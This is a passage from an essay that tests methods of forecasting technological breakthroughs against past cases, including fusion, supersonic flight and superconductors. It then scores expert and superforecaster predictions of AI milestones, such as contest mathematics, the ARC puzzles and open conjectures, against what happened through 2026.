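How closely computers now match people at transcribing speech depends on the test. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, disputed Microsoft's claim. They paid for more careful transcription, and their best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) matched that with a new system a few months later, but 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appeared in the training data. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for the best transcriber. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic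 evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, put the leading system's error rate at 5–12% on spontaneous speech and about 2% on speech read aloud. When they tested a good open-source system on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and most of the wrong words changed the meaning.

### Fusion power

Governments began serious work on controlled fusion in about 1951. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but withdrew the claim a few months later.

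The usual measure of progress in fusion is the product of the hot fuel's density, its temperature and how long the machine holds its heat. In magnetic machines, this number roughly doubled every two years from the late 1960s to the 1990s. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Another eightfold rise in the measure would probably have been more than enough for a power plant, and at the old pace it would have come by about 2003. Instead, the best results of the 1990s stood for more than 25 years.

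The extrapolation failed because progress in fusion had depended on building ever larger machines, and the next one, ITER, was too expensive for any single country. Its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and under the schedule announced in 2024 it will start research in 2034. A forecaster who had measured progress per machine instead of per year would have been less surprised by the delay.

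Laser fusion, a different approach, did reach its milestone. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. At the start of 2013, 62 years into the record, the time-based rule gave such a result a 14% chance within ten years. By 2025 the facility had raised its fusion yield to 8.6 megajoules.

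This is still a long way from a power plant. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, so the fusion energy was about 1% of what went in. A commercial plant would also have to fire several times a second. Private companies, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts and Helion in Washington State, are building machines that they hope will do better. As of the end of 2026, nobody sells electricity from fusion.

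In 2016, the time-based rule gave commercial fusion a 13% chance of arriving within ten years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 2.7%. Both forecasts look reasonable in retrospect. Raising them sharply after the ignition result would have been a mistake for the period to 2026, because ignition removed one scientific obstacle but left the problems of engineering and cost.

### Supersonic flight

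Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 until October 2003. Forecasts from the 1960s had predicted a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Airlines took 14 Concordes, and apart from a brief Soviet service in the late 1970s, nobody else flew passengers that fast.

Supersonic airliners worked, so more research on how to fly faster than sound wouldn't have helped much. The obstacles were fuel costs, noise and a 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. No airline has started a new supersonic service.

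Counting from the end of Concorde's service, the time-based rule gave a 43% chance that a new supersonic passenger service would start between 2016 and 2026. That was far too high, as the rule's estimates tend to be when the record is short. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 3.1%.

Progress in military aircraft speed also stalled, and the speed record gives us a series to extrapolate. The official record rose from 1,132 mph in 1956 to 2,193 mph in 1976, or 53 mph a year. At that pace it would now be about 4,850 mph. The 1976 record still stands because air forces turned to missiles and stealth aircraft and no longer had much use for faster planes.

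### Choosing cases with hindsight

The four surges make the methods look worse than they are, partly because each forecast was made shortly before the success, when any method that gives less than 100% must seem too pessimistic. A fairer test for powered flight is to make a new ten-year forecast every year from 1800 to 1903. Flight arrived within the ten years covered by 10 of those 104 forecasts, starting with the one from 1894.

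Under the time-based rule, counted from 1799, about 24 of the ten-year forecasts should have come true. The rule gave powered flight a 91% chance within ten years in 1800 and a 50% chance in 1809. Its squared errors add up to 16.8, compared with 9.6 for a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 10 for a forecast of "no chance" every year, where lower is better. The rule's early optimism added slightly more to its total than its pessimism in the last ten years.

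The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Writers retell the story of the Wright brothers because they succeeded. Just before the four surges, the time-based rule gave an average chance of 14% that a surge would come within ten years. If such forecasts are accurate, about one in seven comes true, so alongside these four successes there should be about 25 technologies that stayed stalled for another ten years. Candidates include an HIV vaccine, a practical flying car, a permanent artificial heart and a room-temperature superconductor. But nobody has a full list, and the number could be 10 or 250. A handful of famous surges therefore shows that surges happen, but is almost no evidence of how often they do.

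### How common are sudden jumps?

AI Impacts made the largest attempt to find out. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they got these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash bounty, and searching for images of graphs with sudden rises. They then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

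They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. The second ceramic superconductor, for example, was 58 K above the first, which is 141 years of progress at 0.41 K a year. That progress took only one year, so they counted it as a jump of 140 years. They called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend.

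AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps in technological trends. They include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the 93 K superconductor. About 32% of the trends studied had at least one such jump, and the average rate was about 0.001 per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade for a given trend. The investigation describes these figures as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps.

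Even so, 1% per decade isn't an upper bound on the chance that a stalled technology surges, because the study doesn't count many surges as jumps. The neural networks of 2011 cut speech-recognition errors by a third. At the rate of improvement from 2000 to 2004, that is less than seven years of progress, below the study's minimum of ten. The method also subtracts the years since the last data point, so it records no jump for a technology that makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once.

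Jumps also depend on what people choose to measure. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace points out that aeroplanes then became much faster over sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, the record jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Someone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have anticipated the jump.

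Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of ships, had far more jumps than the six trends in how well a product did its job, none of which had a large jump. This suggests that a broad measure of usefulness will usually change more smoothly than a record for one feature.

A lasting change in the rate of progress is a better match for a shift. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those trends, at least one change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore signal further fast progress, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. But progress stalled after some jumps. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one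 for about forty years.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged that 12, or 24%, had a big jump. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would mean roughly 10% of technologies had such a jump, or about 0.1% a year, the same rate AI Impacts found.

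His sample is less biased but his judgements are rougher, since he mostly relied on Wikipedia articles. A list of historically important technologies also leaves out those that never worked. The yearly rate is probably too low for modern technologies, because it averages over centuries in which little happened. Only one of his big jumps, printing, came before 1850. When he excluded printing and counted from 1750 or from when work on the technology began, whichever was later, the average wait for a jump was 88 years, or a chance of about 1% a year. That rate is based only on technologies that eventually jumped, so it is too high for one that may never do so.

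A stalled technology that people are still seriously working on seems to have a 1% to 10% chance of surging per decade, on a fair reading of these studies. The lower figure comes from treating the technology like an average trend, and the higher one from assuming that it will surge eventually. The range is a judgement, because neither study sampled stalled technologies and tracked what happened to them.

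### The forecasts compared

The table gives each method's forecast for success within ten years, followed by the result of extrapolation where there was a series to extrapolate:

| Case and date of forecast | Time-based rule | First-trial probability of 1/300 | Success within ten years? | Extrapolation and its error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered flight, 1903, counting from 1799 | 9% | 2.4% | Yes | No series |
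| Superconductor above 77 K, 1986 | 12% | 2.6% | Yes | 2148 at the 1911–1973 pace: 161 years late |
| Western launch at a fifth of the old price, 2010 | 20% | 2.9% | Yes | Flat price: 6.8 times too high by 2018 |
| Speech recognition with 5.9% errors, 2010 | 15% | 2.7% | Yes | 2024 at the average percentage pace: 8 years late |
| Commercial fusion power, 2016 | 13% | 2.7% | No | 2003 at the pace before 1997: at least 23 years early |
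| New supersonic passenger service, 2016 | 43% | 3.1% | No | No series |
| New airspeed record, 2016 | 20% | 2.9% | No | 4,850 mph in 2026 at the 1956–1976 pace: 2.2 times too high |

Extrapolation was too pessimistic when the data came from a slow period and too optimistic when they came from a fast one. It was most accurate for speech recognition, where the data covered both slow and fast periods.

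The average squared penalty on the four surges is 0.74 for the time-based rule and 0.95 for a first-trial probability of 1/300. On the three lasting stalls, it is 0.08 for the time-based rule and less than 0.001 for the 1/300 prior. On these figures, the time-based rule does better overall only if more than about 29% of stalled technologies surge within ten years. Without the supersonic airliner, for which the rule did especially badly, that threshold falls to about 12%. Both thresholds are above the 1% to 10% range for the share that surge, so the 1/300 prior probably does better on a typical stalled technology, even though it did worse on every famous surge.

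But it does better only by giving nearly everything a chance of about 3%, which doesn't help distinguish a surge from a lasting stall. The time-based rule didn't help either, since it gave the lasting stalls a higher average chance (26%) than the surges (14%). The length of a stall didn't separate the two groups. Specific evidence, such as the lift of the 1902 glider or a ceramic that superconducted above the supposed limit, sometimes did, but it often came only a year or so before the success.

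## Testing the methods on AI since 2015

By the end of 2015, sixty years of AI research had not produced AGI. The invented field also failed for sixty years before its shift, so the forecasts for AI are the same as the forecasts for that field. The time-based rule gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving within ten years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave it 2.7%. AGI didn't arrive in those ten years. Both methods had made that the more likely outcome, but so would a forecast of 40%, so the result is only weak evidence about which methods are good.

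People also disagree about what would count as AGI. Since 2016, surveys of AI researchers have asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a different test, which leaves out physical tasks. To pass, a commercial system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

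A fairer test of the methods uses narrower milestones that somebody wrote down in advance and that AI has since reached or missed.

### Go, contest mathematics and laundry

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. At least 24 of them considered each of 32 milestones. These are some of the median dates:

| Milestone | Even odds by | What happened |
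| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at high school | Early 2026 | Achieved about 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | Early 2034 | No known success |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Achieved by November 2025 |
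| Routinely think up and prove theorems that top journals would publish | Late 2059 | Proofs in 2026, thinking up theorems less clear |

The Go question is harder than it sounds because the program must win after playing only about as many games as a human champion has. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, but it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, overtook it in 2017 after 4.9 million games, which is still about a hundred times as many as Lee had played. The median date of 2034 may therefore be right.

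AlphaGo's victory does test forecasts that people made before it. Programs had played complete games of Go since the late 1960s. At the end of 2015, after about 47 years of failure, the time-based rule put the chance of a program beating a top professional within ten years at 10/(47 + 10), or 18%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance was 2.8%. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, had guessed in 2014 that a victory would take about ten years, but it took less than two.

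The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The survey's median forecast was therefore at least 24 years too late.

The theorem milestone is harder to date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by early 2026, AI models had solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions, with varying amounts of human help. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had worked on that problem for sixty years, and the model solved it with an approach they had not tried. Within weeks, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved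 another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

People posed these problems, so solving them doesn't show that AI can think up publishable theorems, only that it can prove them. If we count proofs alone, the median was about 33 years too late. The time-based rule would have done worse. Programs have proved theorems since 1956, so in 2016 the rule would have given a 50% chance by 2076 and a 15% chance by the end of 2026.

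Some mathematicians misjudged the speed of AI progress even when forecasting only a few years ahead. In 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto made a bet in which he gave AI a 25% chance of writing papers at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030, and a year later he expected to lose.

The survey predicted some milestones too early and others too late. Researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. In 2022, the year forecast for laundry, the best research robots still needed more than a minute for each garment. Moving every date earlier would have improved the Putnam forecast but made the laundry forecast worse, so no single correction would have fixed both.

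### Dates for machines that do everything better

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version in 2014, so a forecaster at the end of 2015 could have used it. The median expert gave even odds that machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050.

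The 2016 survey set a higher standard, with machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results for 2022 and 2023, the second of which had 2,778 respondents. For comparison, the last column of the table shows when the time-based rule, counting from 1956, gave even odds of AGI:

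| Year of survey | Researchers' date for even odds | Time-based rule's date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 (most professions) | 2040–2050 | 2070 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2076 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 2082 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2088 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2090 |

Each further year without AGI makes the time-based rule's date two years later, because its median wait grows as the record gets longer. The researchers' date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

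One group moved the other way. Among people who answered in 2016 and again in the 2019 survey, the combined date went from 2062 to 2076. That 14-year delay in three years is larger than the rule would have produced.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts don't show whether experts have become more or less optimistic since 2023, because the panel answered a different question. The median expert gave a date of 2050 for AGI, and the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Without the assumption, the experts' even odds come at roughly 2057. The question also requires more than half of the panel's members to agree that AGI exists, which could take some time after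 it arrives.

Even within one survey, the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, though an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it in 34. The change between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence than either date, because the question stayed the same.

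### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts with a near deadline are easier to score. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by September 2025. On AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

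| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised all of these scores. Both groups therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the whole set, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The average squared error was 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% each time.

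The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they hadn't simply assumed that technology in general moves slowly. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were 32 and 60 times too high, respectively.

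Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is good evidence for using the record as a default, but it doesn't help much with AI, where large, rapid changes surprised the forecasters.

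Superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, and domain experts gave it 9%. The experts' better scores on AI questions are only a modest reason to prefer their number, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all questions and short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks.

### FrontierMath and the forecasts of 2025

In October 2026, Todd scored more recent forecasts, including his own. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

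| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

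Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the other forecasters, but he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the time horizon even less accurately. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's 2026 survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed three weeks later, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

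Todd attributes part of his error to the scale he used. If progress multiplies a test score, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had counted percentage points instead, so he treated it as equal to going from 10% to 12%.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale matters. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, and 40% by the end of 2025. A forecaster extrapolating that trend to September 2026 by adding the same number of percentage points each month would have predicted about 65%. Because no score can exceed 100%, a better version of Todd's multiplying scale uses the odds of solving a problem, which had risen roughly 33-fold, from about 1:49 to 2:3. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each month gives about 87%. The actual score was 94%, so the scale accounts for most of the first forecast's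 error, and faster progress accounts for the rest.

Not everybody was too cautious. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast from a 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Most respondents expected human-level AI fairly soon.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* first estimated that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, and an update raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's yearly revenue was around $65 billion.

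Company leaders also predicted advances too early, but only slightly, in Todd's judgement. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The boldest claims fail even with that correction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site collects what it considers the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't represent AI forecasts in general.

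### Forecasts that did not come from the record

These errors count against extrapolation and counting failures only if the forecasters used those methods, and most of them probably didn't. Two thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey thought progress was accelerating, which means few of them can have simply projected an average past rate. In every survey, the forecasters also gave earlier dates for human-level machines than the time-based rule does, and their dates didn't get later over time, as the rule requires them to.

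The forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad show how easily a number can agree with the record of failure without being derived from it. In mid-2022, the time-based rule, counting from 1956, gave a 3.5/(66.5 + 3.5), or 5%, chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 0.9%. The superforecasters' 2.3% falls between these, and the experts' 8.6% is a little above both. But Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that his company had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI only since 2018. Counting from then leaves four years of failure, and the rule gives 47%. Anyone deriving a forecast from the failures would have had to choose between these start dates, and could have defended either.

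At the beginning of 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. These forecasts were too low, but they would have been too high if progress had returned to the old trend. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his forecasts became more accurate.

Todd's worst miss had a different cause. In 2025 he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This was a theory about how AI works, and a forecaster could have held it whether the previous decade had brought rapid progress or none.

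The same may be true of many AI researchers. In 2023 their median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was 2050. Todd reports that another survey, in December 2024, gave a later date, about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after that second survey.

### A test with open conjectures

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the record gives a number in advance. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, AI Impacts) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when people posed and settled them. It estimated the share still open after any given number of years, using a method that also draws on unsettled conjectures. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. Davidson's yearly chance of 1/170 comes from this half-life, since ln 2/117 is about 1/170.

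An exponential curve means that the hazard rate stays constant. In these data, a conjecture that had been open for 150 years was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as one that had been open for ten. The time-based rule would have given the older conjecture a much smaller chance.

The test also needs a list that nobody chose with the answers in mind. The Manifold prediction market question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the 129 conjectures that Wikipedia listed as open on 1 August 2025. At the old rate, mathematicians should settle about 0.76 conjectures from this list a year (129/170).

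In 2026 AI helped settle at least three well-known problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum computers' advantage on most random inputs, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). In December Claude constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

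If somebody had named exactly these three problems at the start of the year, the chance of all three falling would have been 1 in 170³, or about 1 in 4.9 million. But nobody did. They are on this list because AI settled them, and if three others had fallen, those would be here instead. The right comparison is with all the problems that would have seemed equally notable:

| Size of the pool | Expected number settled in a year | Chance of three or more |
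| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1 in 4.9 million |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 129 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 500 | 2.9 | 56% |

The correction can remove nearly all of the surprise. The Riemann hypothesis belongs in a pool of ten problems, but the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was known mainly to specialists, and a pool that included every problem of its standing might well have 500. Three solutions in a year would then be about what we would expect at the old rate, and only AI's part in them would be unusual.

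According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides these three by October 2026. At the old rate of 1/170 a year, even 200 solutions would require a pool of 34,000 notable conjectures. The comparison is rough because many of these problems were probably easier than the ones Wikipedia lists, but it is hard to see how the old rate could account for so many solutions.

The Millennium Prize Problems allow a stricter test, since the Clay Institute fixed the list 26 years ago and forecasters were using it as a milestone for AI well before 2026. The old rate fit the list well through 2025. From the list's publication to the end of that year, the seven problems were open for a combined total of about 157 years. At a rate of 1/170 per problem per year, mathematicians should have settled 0.9 problems in that time. They settled one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman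 proved in 2002 and 2003.

With six problems left, the expected number of solutions in 2026 was 6/170, or 0.035. The chance of at least one was about 3.5%, so the Riemann hypothesis alone makes the year a surprise. In September OpenAI had also published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The chance of two or more solutions in one year was about 1 in 2,000.

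Bergal warns of several biases in the estimate of 1/170. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate look too high. Conjectures may also become notable because they are unusually hard, and the last hundred years of the curve rest on few cases. These problems matter little to the result, because even if the true rate were twice as high, the chance of settling two of the six in a year would be only about 1 in 500.

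A forecaster can turn this into a probability that the rate has shifted. Suppose that a shift due to AI would raise each problem's yearly chance of being settled to 20%. The chance of settling at least one of the six in a year would then be 74%, about 21 times as high as under the old rate. Somebody who started 2026 with a 20% probability of such a shift should have raised it to 84% based on the Riemann hypothesis alone. The 20% yearly rate is invented, but any rate far above 1/170 gives a similar answer.

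The old rate is also a useful check on forecasts. At that rate, there are even odds that somebody will solve one of six problems within 117/6, or about 20, years. Counting from December 2024, that means 2044, ten years before the date AI researchers gave for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 was slightly below the 8% chance, at the old rate, that anybody would solve one by then. Both forecasts would have made sense if AI had added little to what mathematicians could already do.

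Other forecasters expected AI to matter, but not so soon. In 2025, the 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, compared with 3.5% at the old rate. The experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave about 81% and another quarter about 30%. Traders on the small Manifold market gave AI a 13% chance of settling one of the 129 conjectures before 2027, and a later copy of the page shows 29%.

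P versus NP, the Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. That is only weak evidence against a shift, because even if the yearly chance of a solution had risen to 20%, any one of the six problems would have had an 80% chance of staying unsolved through 2026.

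## Slow spells and slow areas in AI today

Progress in AI has seemed to stall several times since 2015, and each time some people took the pause as evidence that AGI was far off. Three of these pauses, which lasted between six months and five years, ended long enough ago for us to see what followed.

### After AlphaGo

*Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay from late 2018, disputes the idea that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and puts the chance at no more than 1–2%. Its simplest argument is an extrapolation. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol more than two years earlier, and by the essay's account there had been no comparable breakthrough since. The essay argues that if AGI were close, ground-breaking results should have been arriving all the time.

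A pause can lower a forecast that much, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose breakthroughs come at random, once a year on average if AGI is less than ten years away and once every five years if it isn't. A gap of two and a half years then has an 8% chance in the first case and a 61% chance in the second, so it lowers a 10% forecast of AGI within ten years to 1.5%. If breakthroughs come once every two years on average when AGI is close, the same gap lowers the forecast to 5%.

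The author also overlooked a breakthrough, the transformer, which Google researchers had published in June 2017 and which is the design behind current language models. By October 2018 OpenAI and Google had each trained transformers on large amounts of ordinary text and then adapted them to many different tasks. This was an early form of the progress the author wanted to see, such as a program that could play many games well after training on one. People often take years to recognise a breakthrough, so almost any list of breakthroughs will include few from the most recent years.

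One commenter on the essay predicted that within a decade AI would summarise text, write news that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's, and do high-school mathematics. AI could do all three by 2024. The essay's own forecast runs until late 2028, so it hasn't failed yet.

The essay's better argument doesn't depend on the pause. If ignorance about the future justified giving AGI a 10% chance within ten years, it would also justify 10% for advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. With twenty such independent possibilities, the chance that at least one would happen in that time would be 88%. This is a reason to start from a low prior, as Davidson did, and the quiet years add little to that case.

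### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and Chollet designed them so that memorised knowledge would help little.

The language model GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles in 2020, and the much more capable GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Programs written specially for ARC improved from about 21% in 2020 to 33% in early 2024. That June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than $1 million for solving the puzzles, arguing that progress towards AGI had stalled and that the field needed new ideas.

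In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. At the average pace since 2020, language models would have reached that score in about 2080 and the specialised programs in about 2038. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

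Chollet was right that larger models of the old kind wouldn't solve ARC, much as Fortner was right about the old methods of speech recognition. But the new idea came within six months of the prize, and no one could have predicted that timing from the four years of low scores.

With much more computing power, o3 scored 88%. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reports that this cost $4,500 per question, and that OpenAI matched the performance a year later for $11 (Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). In March 2025 Chollet's team released a harder set of puzzles, and the best models at first solved only a few per cent of them. By December one model solved more than half.

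Solving the first set of Chollet's puzzles didn't produce AGI, and he had never said it would. The puzzles measure one ability that AI lacked, so we can't tell from the stall or its end how far away AGI is.

### The longer forecasts of late 2025

Reasoning models made many people expect AGI soon, but expectations then shifted later. According to Wiblin, forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031 when asked at the start of 2025, and in November 2033 a year later. The expected date therefore moved back 28 months in about a year, compared with 24 months under the time-based rule.

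The forecasters had better reasons than the passing of a year. Many people had hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also make models better at messier work. It mostly didn't, and models that had become much better at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight. Wiblin also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, whose analysis suggested that most of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Companies could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but they didn't have enough chips to increase it another hundredfold.

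Wiblin explained this reasoning in January 2026 but said he wasn't confident in it. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time they had found something else to scale up.

Measured AI progress hardly slowed during the gloom about AI in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. In the data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by 6.5 points in the first half of 2025 and 5.2 in the second, a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores. By November 2025 the best score was 154.

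A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, up 20 points, compared with a rise of about 12 during 2025 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People who had expected slower gains in 2026 were wrong on this measure. It is still unclear whether they were also wrong to move their AGI dates to 2033.

### A faster trend since 2024

The same index provides the clearest public evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It compared one straight line through these records with two lines that meet at a break. The two lines fit best with the break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

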